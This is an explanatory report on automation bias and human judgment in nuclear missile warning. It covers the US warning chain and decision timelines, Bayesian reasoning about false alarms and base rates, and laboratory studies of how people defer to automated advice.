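# Automation bias and human judgment under time pressure in nuclear crisis decisions

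## How a missile warning reaches a leader, and the errors people make with it

The United States and Russia watch for nuclear attack with infrared satellites and ground radars. If these sensors report incoming missiles, military officers, and then the head of state, have minutes to decide whether the report is true. They must judge from displays, phone calls with others who cannot see the missiles either, and what they already believed about the other side's intentions.

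The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). That helps only if the human can tell a bad report from a good one. People sometimes show automation bias, which means they rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking other evidence. They also sometimes dismiss correct warnings. In a nuclear crisis, the first mistake could start a war over a false alarm, and the second could leave a country unprepared for a real attack.

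Outsiders know the US warning chain best because Congress has investigated it and the military has released parts of its procedures. Russia uses the same two types of sensor, but far less of its procedure is public.

### From the satellite to the president

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, and satellites detect the hot exhaust. Computers compare each signal with the signatures of earlier launches. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a US Senate report on a run of computer failures, explain that this is not enough because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, and a system sensitive enough to miss no launch will pick up many of them. Radar provides a second check because it tracks the body of the missile instead of its heat. Coastal radars should detect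 submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

Dual phenomenology is the rule that both kinds of sensor should confirm an attack. The Congressional Research Service quotes the official wording as "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Sunlight on cloud may fool an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. The rule guards against a fault in one type of sensor but does little about faults further along, where computers merge the data and pass them on. In June 1980, a failed chip in a communications device caused the displays at two command posts to show missiles when the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Officers compared the two feeds and saw the mismatch within minutes.

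*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, describes two further checks. Analysts weigh the sensor data against the international situation, and a conference of command posts pools several independent sources.

People along the warning chain make different judgments. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a 2011 US Strategic Command document that divides missile warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means deciding whether a signal is a missile or something in the background, such as aurora, solar glare or a known satellite. Discrimination means using the missile's launch location and direction to work out whether it threatens anyone the United States protects. Notification sends the result to the command centres by computer link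 and by voice. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air and missile warning command, then judges whether North America is under attack. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published on openparliament.ca, NORAD's deputy commander said that the object might be a research launch and that all later events in the chain depend on this assessment.

More senior people join as suspicion of an attack grows. Under the 1980 system, duty officers at four command posts first held a "missile display conference". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, during the Cold War NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened the conference. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch was a threat. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in people such as the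 Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began steps to protect the forces. The president took part only in a "missile attack conference".

Very few warnings got that far. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, another 147 over possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. No missile attack conference had ever taken place. Hayes found no comparable public figures for recent years.

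One of the four, in March 1980, was set off by real missiles, which Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands area in a training exercise. The computed area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference lasted five minutes, according to a declassified White House memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection. By the end of it, NORAD knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

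If a warning passed all these checks, the president would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military advisers (Congressional Research Service, 2024). These advisers would assess the attack for the president, and the head of Strategic Command would explain the options for retaliation. Only the president has the authority to order a launch.

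*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives approximate times for the sequence in an attack by Russian intercontinental missiles. Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed the schedule as an outside expert.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who judges what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust | Nobody yet; the data go out automatically |
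| By 4 | Warning teams state their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command judge the sensor data |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers alert the president and call advisers | The two commanders take a briefing from their teams |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and the likely casualties | The commander recommends a response |
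| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | Warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | The president judges the warning and the response together |
| 17–20 | The president gives an identifying code, and the Pentagon sends the order | Staff check identity only |
| 20–27 | Crews launch the silo missiles | Crews check that the order is authentic |
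| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

This leaves the president about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) reports analysts' estimate of less than ten minutes, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. The estimates differ partly because they have different starting points. In Blair's schedule, the president hears the options before the radars have confirmed anything. If confirmation arrives only at minute 15, the president has two minutes left with both kinds of sensor in agreement, which is close to Lewis's figure.

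The president also cannot count on much debate. According to Blair, the other senior advisers on the call listen passively unless the president asks for their views, and some of them have failed to join in time during exercises and real events.

Missiles launched from submarines near the US coast could arrive in about fifteen minutes, half the flight time from Russian territory. Radar would also confirm the attack earlier. But Blair allows five minutes between the president's choice and the first launch from a silo, so a president who wanted to fire before impact would have to choose by minute 10, just as the briefing in Blair's schedule ends. The same missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the warning system might work at full strength only briefly.

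### Launch on warning and the deadline

The deadline exists because of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. Lewis and some others call it launch under attack. Without that option, a president could wait to see whether any warheads exploded.

The option to launch before incoming warheads arrive exists because of land-based missiles. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find, and a bomber can take off and later return. A missile in a silo cannot move, and the other side knows where it is, so a president who wants to use it must launch it before the warheads hit. Launching also takes time. A 1975 RAND report, released by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

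The early northern radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, and infrared satellites made launch on warning more practical from the early 1970s, according to the National Security Archive. The Carter and Reagan administrations then wrote this option into the US nuclear war plan.

No rule obliges a president to launch. Chambers and colleagues stress that the president can keep gathering information or choose another course, and that under several administrations US policy has been not to depend on launch on warning for deterrence. If an attack threatened only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. The pressure to launch would become severe only in a massive attack that seemed likely to disarm the country, which they consider extremely unlikely. They add that a president might fear that the attack would kill the leadership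 or cut its links to the forces, and might want to give the order while it could still get through.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some experts, however, see the greatest risk of miscalculation in combining one person's sole authority to order a launch with the option to launch on warning. Lewis adds that nobody could cancel the order if the alarm then proved false.

Chambers and colleagues call the probability of a mass launch against no real threat "extremely low". Their best evidence is that officers correctly identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. This is good evidence of the officers' judgment, but it tells us little about how presidents would decide, because none had to choose whether to use nuclear weapons in response to those warnings. Chambers and colleagues also describe a second kind of miscalculation,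 in which a president who lacks confidence in a correct assessment waits when a prompt order would have prevented further strikes.

### False alarms, missed warnings and human error

A *false alarm* is a warning of an attack that is not happening, like the one caused by a faulty chip in June 1980. A *missed warning* is a real attack that the system does not report or that people do not believe. For example, Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

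Engineers can reduce one of these failures by accepting more of the other. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction states that the balance between a warning system's performance and its rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted, but that nobody can eliminate such reports. Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, because troops have very little time to take cover. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks this requirement is likely to mislead, because information in a real crisis is normally degraded.

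People can add their own errors to those of the equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two usual forms of automation bias. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong automated output. For example, a duty officer reports high confidence in an attack because the satellite display shows one, even though radars that should have detected the missiles by then have not. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a radar operator notices strange tracks but lets them pass because the computer raised no alarm.

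The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. A commander would make this error by dismissing a correct, radar-confirmed report because they were convinced the other side would never attack. Kahn and colleagues discuss a similar "bias against the automation" in the US Navy's use of its Aegis air-defence system.

A bad outcome does not prove that anyone was biased. Someone can weigh the evidence properly, believe a well-tested sensor, and still be wrong. Disbelieving the sensor may also turn out to be right only by luck. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a satellite report of five American missiles in 1983, was right, but that does not by itself show that he reasoned well.

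The automated output also reaches people in different forms. A watch officer looks at sensor data and can compare one feed with another. When time is shortest, a president would get the assessment over a voice or video conference, and Chambers and colleagues worry that this falls short of the visual aids presidents have for other emergencies, such as hurricanes. In 2019 the US Air Force was leading work on a decision-support system for this purpose, meaning software that offers an assessment or recommendation but leaves the decision to a person. Until presidents have such a system, they can defer to the machine only by relying on officers, who may or may not have checked its output.

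### Why direct evidence is scarce

Nobody can measure directly how often leaders and officers would make these errors. No state with a missile warning system has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so researchers cannot compare how people treat true and false warnings of one. Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there is little data from nuclear crises of any sort. Much of what exists is secret. Strategic Command released its 2011 instruction only in 2018, and blacked out the measures it uses to score the warning system's performance. Other records were never kept. Before June 1980, NORAD did not log false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could give the senators only an estimate of two or three a year. Experiments cannot replace the missing data, because the subjects know that no missiles are coming.

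Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. Probability theory shows how much an alarm should change a person's belief, but the calculation needs a base rate, the probability of an attack before the alarm sounded, which nobody knows. Laboratory experiments can vary a machine's accuracy and count the errors people make with it, though usually on simple tasks with little at stake. Crisis simulations and war games address the right subject, but the players don't have to live with the consequences. Field studies in places such as hospitals and cockpits observe how staff respond to alarms in their actual work, but those alarms sound far more often than a nuclear warning reaches a president, and the staff usually learn soon afterwards whether an alarm was true. Records of actual missile warnings cover the right decision and the right people, but there are few of them, and some rely on what participants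 remembered years later. None of these warnings ended in a nuclear launch, so researchers have no failure to compare with the successes.

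## How far an alarm should change belief when attacks are rare

To judge whether an officer trusts an alarm too much or too little, we need to know how likely the alarm is to signal a real attack. That probability depends on how often the sensor catches real attacks, how often it raises false alarms, and how often attacks occur, which is the base rate. For missile warning, governments keep the first two numbers secret and nobody knows the third. An invented example still shows which numbers matter most and how badly intuition can mislead.

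### Hits, misses and the threshold between them

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work in the 1950s on picking signals out of noise, sorts a sensor's results into four kinds. If there is an attack, the sensor either raises the alarm (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is no attack, it either raises a false alarm or correctly stays silent.

A satellite measures a continuous quantity, such as the brightness of a heat source, so someone has to choose the level that triggers an alarm. *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) describes this threshold as the point that turns graded evidence into a yes or a no. Lowering it produces fewer misses but more false alarms. Only a better sensor reduces both, which is why *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) treats accuracy and the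 choice of threshold as separate problems.

Suppose a sensor gives one verdict every half hour. It detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 half-hour windows without an attack. A year has 17,520 half hours, so this sensor would produce one or two false alarms a year. That is close to the US record of serious alerts. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses figures for 1977 to 1983 with either two threat assessment conferences or none in each year.

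### From an alarm to a probability

If the base rate is one attack in a million windows, the sensor will almost certainly catch that attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms over the same million windows. Only about one alarm in 101 is real, so an officer who sees an alarm should put the chance of attack at about 1%.

If the base rate rises to 1 in 1,000, a million windows contain 1,000 attacks. The sensor catches 990 of them and still gives about 100 false alarms, so an alarm now means a 91% chance of attack.

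Bayes' rule gives these results directly. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. Here it is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. Odds of one to a million become about one to 100, and odds of one to 999 become about ten to one.

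The common mistake, the base-rate fallacy, is to read the false-alarm rate as the chance that the alarm is wrong. Someone who hears that the sensor gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 windows may feel 99.99% sure of an attack when the right figure is 1%. That person would be trusting a very accurate machine far more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who dismissed the same alarm at the higher base rate would be trusting it too little.

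Both base rates are pessimistic. One in a million half hours means an attack every 57 years on average. One in 1,000 means an attack every three weeks on average, so it suits only a very grave crisis.

When attacks are rare, how far an alarm should raise belief in an attack depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely changes the likelihood ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten makes the ratio ten times larger. Computer security has the same problem, because nearly all network traffic is harmless. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that an intrusion detection system needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. It finds that people in the field still have no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be.

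The probability of an attack after an alarm also depends on the sensor's threshold. If engineers lowered the threshold so that the sensor caught 99.9% of attacks but raised a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 windows, that probability would fall from 91% to 50% at the higher base rate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) therefore argue that choosing a threshold sensibly requires information about the base rate.

### What a second sensor adds

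Dual phenomenology provides very strong evidence of an attack if satellites and radars fail independently. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellite, and an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If both report an attack, their likelihood ratios multiply. At the base rate of one in a million, the first alarm raises the chance of attack to 1% and the second raises it to 99%.

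That multiplication fails if the sensors can share a cause of error. Suppose that in one false alarm out of ten, whatever triggered the first sensor's report also triggers a report from the second. The cause might be a fault in the computer that merges their data, like the chip failure of June 1980. Then, if there is no attack, the chance of the second report is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000, and that report raises the probability of an attack from 1% to only 9%.

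Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a model for intelligence analysts that treats dependent sources as a single source. This stops an analyst from counting the same mistake twice, but only if the analyst already knows the sources are dependent.

| Base rate per window | One alarm | Two alarms, independent sensors | Two alarms, one false alarm in ten shared | One alarm, then silence from an independent sensor |
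|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99.99% | 91% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.999% | 99% | 9% |

The last column shows the chance of attack when the radar is silent. At the highest base rate, silence lowers that chance from 91% to 9%, because the radar would miss only one real attack in 100. Shared causes of false alarms weaken this evidence much less than they weaken a second alarm. If one false alarm in ten were shared, silence would still lower the chance to 10%. A second sensor that might share faults with the first is therefore better at exposing a false alarm than at confirming a true one.

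But a lack of radar detections is evidence against an attack only if radar could have detected the missiles by then. In Blair's schedule, the president's briefing starts at minute 9, before ground radars can detect intercontinental missiles, so a quiet radar screen at that point leaves the probability of a real attack at 91%. If radar would have detected half of all real attacks by then, a quiet screen would lower the probability only to 83%.

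Silence can also be a sign of attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model to the days before Pearl Harbor, when US listeners lost all radio signals from the Japanese aircraft carriers after 26 November 1941. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines reported no sign of fleet movement. But two American commanders had written in March that a raiding force might reach Hawaii without any warning from intelligence. A fleet on its way to attack Hawaii would probably keep radio silence, so the loss of signals should have raised the estimated chance that such a fleet was at sea.

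### How sure is sure enough

A probability doesn't settle what to do. That also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *F* be the extra harm from launching when there is no attack, compared with holding fire. Let *M* be the extra harm from holding fire when the attack is real, compared with launching. If the chance of attack is *p*, launching carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding fire carries *p* × *M*. Launching does less expected harm only if

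*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a mistaken launch is four times as bad as a missed chance to launch, the threshold for launching is an 80% probability that the attack is real, and a single alarm at the highest base rate would exceed it. If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and the same alarm would fall well short.

*M* covers only what a launch would save, mainly the silo missiles and perhaps the ability to give orders. It is easy to overestimate by counting the people the incoming warheads would kill, because launching does not stop those warheads. *F* includes a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened. A country with submarines that can retaliate later should therefore set a very high threshold, while a country that expects to lose its whole force in the first strike will be tempted to set a lower one.

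In the RAND paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) derived the same formula for a government considering a first strike. His "critical risk" is the probability of an enemy strike at which that government would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He worried most that vulnerable weapons would lower it. Fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe would add to the damage of an American first strike but would probably not survive a Soviet one, so they would lower the critical risk on both sides. If it fell low enough, even the ambiguous signals that every warning system occasionally produces could make a first strike look rational. His analysis assumes, however, that the government strikes before the enemy has launched. Once enemy missiles are in the air, a launch can no longer destroy them on the ground, so *M* is smaller and the threshold should be higher.

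In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, a paper from the US National Defense University, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe combine Bayes' rule with the number of deaths each of the two errors would cause. They conclude that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launch on warning if the retaliation might be of any size, but that it could be rational if satellites confirmed a limited attack of, say, ten missiles. The first conclusion is more convincing. They weigh the deaths from the attack against the deaths from acting wrongly, as though acting would prevent the attack. That makes sense for some decisions, but a retaliatory launch wouldn't stop missiles already in flight. A country also loses least by waiting when the attack is only ten missiles, since nearly all of its forces would survive.

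The formula also explains why warning systems have early steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. Commanders can recall bombers after takeoff, for example, so a chance of attack of 1% or less may justify sending them into the air. But Standley and colleagues point out that the other side might see the bombers take off and have to decide whether to launch on warning itself.

### The value of a few more minutes

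So far the choice has been between launching and not launching, but there is usually a third option, waiting for the radar. Doctors face a similar choice when they can order another test before deciding whether to treat. For this case, Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor should leave the patient untreated, above the upper one the doctor should treat at once, and in between the test is worth its risks.

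In missile warning, the main risk of waiting for a test result is that the ability to launch may be lost. In the earlier case, where a mistaken launch is four times as bad as a missed chance, the simple threshold for launching is 80%. Suppose that an independent radar will report in five minutes and that, if the attack is real, there is a 10% risk of losing the ability to launch before then. The threshold for launching at once rises to about 97%. A president who is 91% sure should wait unless that risk is as high as 40%. If the chance of attack is below about 1 in 2,500, even a confirming radar report would not raise it to 80%, so there is no reason to hold a launch decision open.

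As the deadline approaches, the option to wait loses value and the threshold falls back towards 80%. The same evidence can therefore justify waiting at minute 9 and launching at minute 17, so a president who changed course this way would not necessarily be panicking.

How long a country can wait depends on where the missiles come from. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives best guesses of how much time US leaders would have for a decision. For intercontinental missiles, they would have about 20 minutes if one kind of sensor is enough to start the decision and 15 if both kinds must report. For missiles from nearby submarines, they would have about three minutes if one kind is enough and effectively none if both must report.

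Blum and Paté-Cornell model waiting more generally. In their model, an analyst compares the expected harm of raising the alert now with that of raising it at each later time, and repeats the comparison whenever a new signal arrives. The model depends on the assumption that the crisis will eventually end in an attack, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption fits Pearl Harbor, but a missile warning system has to allow for the possibility that nobody is going to attack.

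### Why nobody knows the base rate in a crisis

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this reasoning to the US warning and command system. It defines probability as a degree of belief and states that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. No state has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so the probability cannot be estimated from the frequency of past attacks.

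One substitute is the history of ordinary war. From wars between 1816 and 2007, Standley and colleagues estimate an 8.8% chance each year that somebody will attack NATO. Spread evenly over the year, that is a five-in-a-million chance in each half-hour window, and the alarm in the example would raise it to 5%. But nearly all of those wars involved no nuclear weapons, and an average over two centuries cannot show how much the danger rises in a particular week.

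Barrett and colleagues estimate that the yearly probability of nuclear war through a false alarm runs from 0.02% to 7%. They assume that a US–Russian crisis begins in about 2% of years, counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in 50 years, and they allow for anything from zero to 6%. They found no historical case to show how likely a leader in a crisis would be to launch on a false warning that had reached the highest level, so they treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. About half of the average risk comes from crises, although crises take up well under 1% of the time in their model, and this result depends heavily on the guess about leaders.

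Hellman, who applies engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can still be useful. He is probably right about judging whether deterrence is safe enough over decades, but such estimates are too rough for judging a single alarm. As the table shows, a tenfold error in the base rate can change the estimated chance of attack from 50% to 91%. Two independent sensors largely remove this problem, because when both report an attack, the chance that it is real is at least 99% at every base rate in the table.

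### The crisis changes the sensor too

Leaders should believe alarms more readily in a crisis only if the chance of an attack has risen by a larger factor than the false-alarm rate. False alarms will probably become more common, because forces move and exercise more, operators look harder at faint signals, and commanders accept less evidence. If the base rate of attack is 1 in 1,000 and false alarms are ten times as common as in peacetime, the alarm in the example means a 50% chance of attack. If both rates have risen a thousandfold since peacetime, it means a 1% chance, the same as before.

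Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD data to estimate that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. If that is even roughly right, a lengthy crisis could easily produce a serious alarm even when no attack is coming.

US procedure during the Cold War appears to have made this worse. According to a passage from Blair reproduced in Barrett and colleagues' appendix, NORAD gave strategic intelligence (the general assessment of the other side's intentions) the same weight as the satellites or the radars. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so one false alarm from the satellites or the radars could be enough.

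Intelligence should affect the decision by changing the base rate. It can show that an attack has become more likely in the coming days or weeks, whereas a satellite provides evidence about the current half hour. In the example, giving intelligence the same weight as a sensor would multiply the odds of an attack by 9,900 and imply an attack within about two days on average, which few crises could justify. Intelligence may also be counted twice if analysts who expect an attack read an unclear satellite signal as a launch and then cite that signal as separate confirmation. A "high confidence" assessment is hard to use unless the president knows whether it already includes the analysts' expectations.

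Blair also reported that in a crisis NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. If half of all attacks began with sabotage of the sensor, and ordinary faults disabled it in 1 of 100 windows, a failure would mean a 5% chance of attack at the highest base rate. Such a failure would justify checking the other sensors more closely, but it would be much weaker evidence of attack than an alarm.

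Critics also question the low peacetime base rate. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that the US military presumes war would build up slowly, and that this has made it complacent about a surprise first strike, including in how it trains operators. An enemy who knew that officers discount peacetime alarms would have a reason to attack in peacetime. The base rate therefore depends partly on what the enemy thinks the defenders believe, which cannot be learned from records of past alarms.

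## Laboratory experiments on deference to automated advice

Nobody knows how likely an attack is in a given crisis, but in a laboratory the experimenters decide how often the automated advice is right, so they can count how often people follow it when it is wrong. Psychologists working with NASA did this for aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do.

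### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid that monitored the instruments. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up on a screen. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

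Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
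| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Errors of commission were more common. Students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one student followed none of them.

The aid still raised the overall score because it helped with the ordinary events. But a missile warning system exists for a few rare events, and an average doesn't show how people handle those. The overall score would be a good reason to install the aid only if every error were equally serious.

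The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it instead of checking the gauges. Asking officers whether they trust their warning system may therefore reveal little about whether they would check it.

### Professional pilots and accountability

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots rather than students and found that experience did not make them immune. The pilots, who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, took part in simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. One of the tests was a false message that an engine was on fire.

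Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might, for example, sincerely recall an abnormal temperature reading that would have justified it. Anyone reviewing a missile warning faces the same difficulty, and needs to check recorded data if an officer recalls that a second source confirmed the alarm.

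Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that careful pilots describe themselves as accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar result from research on AI hiring tools. Reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

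Keeping a human "in the loop" makes a person responsible for the decision, but these two results give little reason to expect that responsibility alone will make that person check the machine.

### A second person at the same screen

Nuclear warning procedures also rely on several people assessing the same report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a partner helps by comparing two-person crews with people working alone on the same simulated flight task. They found that both were equally likely to make errors of omission and commission. According to Skitka, 144 students took part, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

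If two partners watched independently and each missed about 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The experiment found no significant improvement, so the partners' errors were probably linked. Both partners saw the same instruction on the same screen, and each knew that the other was watching. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people had to spot brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

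In the crew experiment, however, the co-pilot was busy with 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons. An officer whose sole job was to challenge the warning might do better. A parallel NASA study of professional pilots also found automation bias in crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Two officers looking at the same faulty display may agree without adding any evidence. A second officer is therefore most useful when he or she has a different source of evidence and can form a view before hearing the first officer's. The officers who caught the chip fault in June 1980 had two feeds to compare.

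Prompts and training helped only a little. Telling students that they must verify every instruction from the aid did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Training that explained automation bias and how to avoid both kinds of error cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six (43%), but it did not reduce errors of omission. One possible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no instruction.

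### Why people stop checking

People may defer to an aid to save effort, since reading a single message is easier than scanning a map and several gauges. But the students who had the aid did not put the effort they saved into the joystick task, where they performed no better than those without it. They also rated the work as equally difficult.

People may also share responsibility with the computer, treating it as a colleague who has taken over part of the job. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the session, though, so some may have been explaining their performance to themselves.

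A third possibility is that people treat the machine as an authority and believe it over their own reading of the instruments. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that showed participants both sources. In one, a cockpit computer reported a fire in the first of two engines, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Seventy students chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of risk and stated reliability. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the average was 0.01. In similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant, the averages were −0.01 and 0.04.

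So the students in the simulated cockpit probably followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges, rather than because they had read them and still believed the computer. This is encouraging because designers can make other evidence more visible. But a written scenario includes the conflicting evidence and states how reliable each source is, which no missile warning does. The average also hides differences between people, since some students in the aeroplane scenario consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges.

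People may look at the other evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links automation bias to complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, and explains both as problems of attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A watch officer thinking about the next phone call might glance at a quiet radar screen without registering that the radar should have detected something by then, and a supervisor who saw the glance would assume that the officer had checked.

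Students in the scenarios also showed a preference for action that could be mistaken for trust in the machine. In the power plant scenario, either the computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed, while the other source showed nothing wrong. Students tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown, especially when an overheating reactor might release radiation. Automated alarms usually signal a need for action, so part of what experimenters count as deference may be reluctance to do nothing.

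In a missile warning, that reluctance could speed up precautions such as getting bombers off the ground. It is less likely to push a president towards launching, because a mistaken launch would itself be a catastrophe. In the car scenario, participants no longer preferred to stop when stopping meant being stranded in a dangerous neighbourhood.

### Why a more reliable machine may get fewer checks

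Checking a machine's reports takes effort and is useful only when it exposes an error. An operator who checks every report will soon find an error if the machine is wrong once in ten reports. But if it is wrong once in 10,000, the operator may check for years and find nothing, which makes the habit hard to keep up.

If a machine gives wrong reports 10% of the time and its operator catches half of them, errors get through in 5% of cases. If engineers cut the rate of wrong reports to 1% but the operator now catches only a tenth of them, errors get through in 0.9% of cases. The system is more than five times safer, even though the operator now catches errors in only 0.1% of all cases, down from 5%.

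In the cockpit experiment, the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it scored 88.7, barely better than someone who had obeyed it every time. There is also some evidence that doubt encourages checking. According to the correlations in Skitka's report, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, although Skitka draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

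Checking a more reliable machine less often can be reasonable. It becomes automation bias if people rely on the machine's past performance in conditions where it no longer applies, or skip an easy check when an undetected error could be disastrous. Both are dangers in a nuclear crisis, when false alarms may become more common and an operator's confidence is still based on years of peacetime performance.

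### Time pressure and current AI tools

Several theorists expect people to defer more to automated advice under time pressure because they have less capacity to check it. Experimental results are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) contrast Rice and colleagues (2008), who found greater dependence on automation under time pressure, with Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less reliance in time-critical situations.

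Related research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, is just as mixed. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' performance with the help of an AI system, and those with less time stayed closer to the system's answer. Zong and Guo (2022) found no significant effect of time pressure when consumers judged prices.

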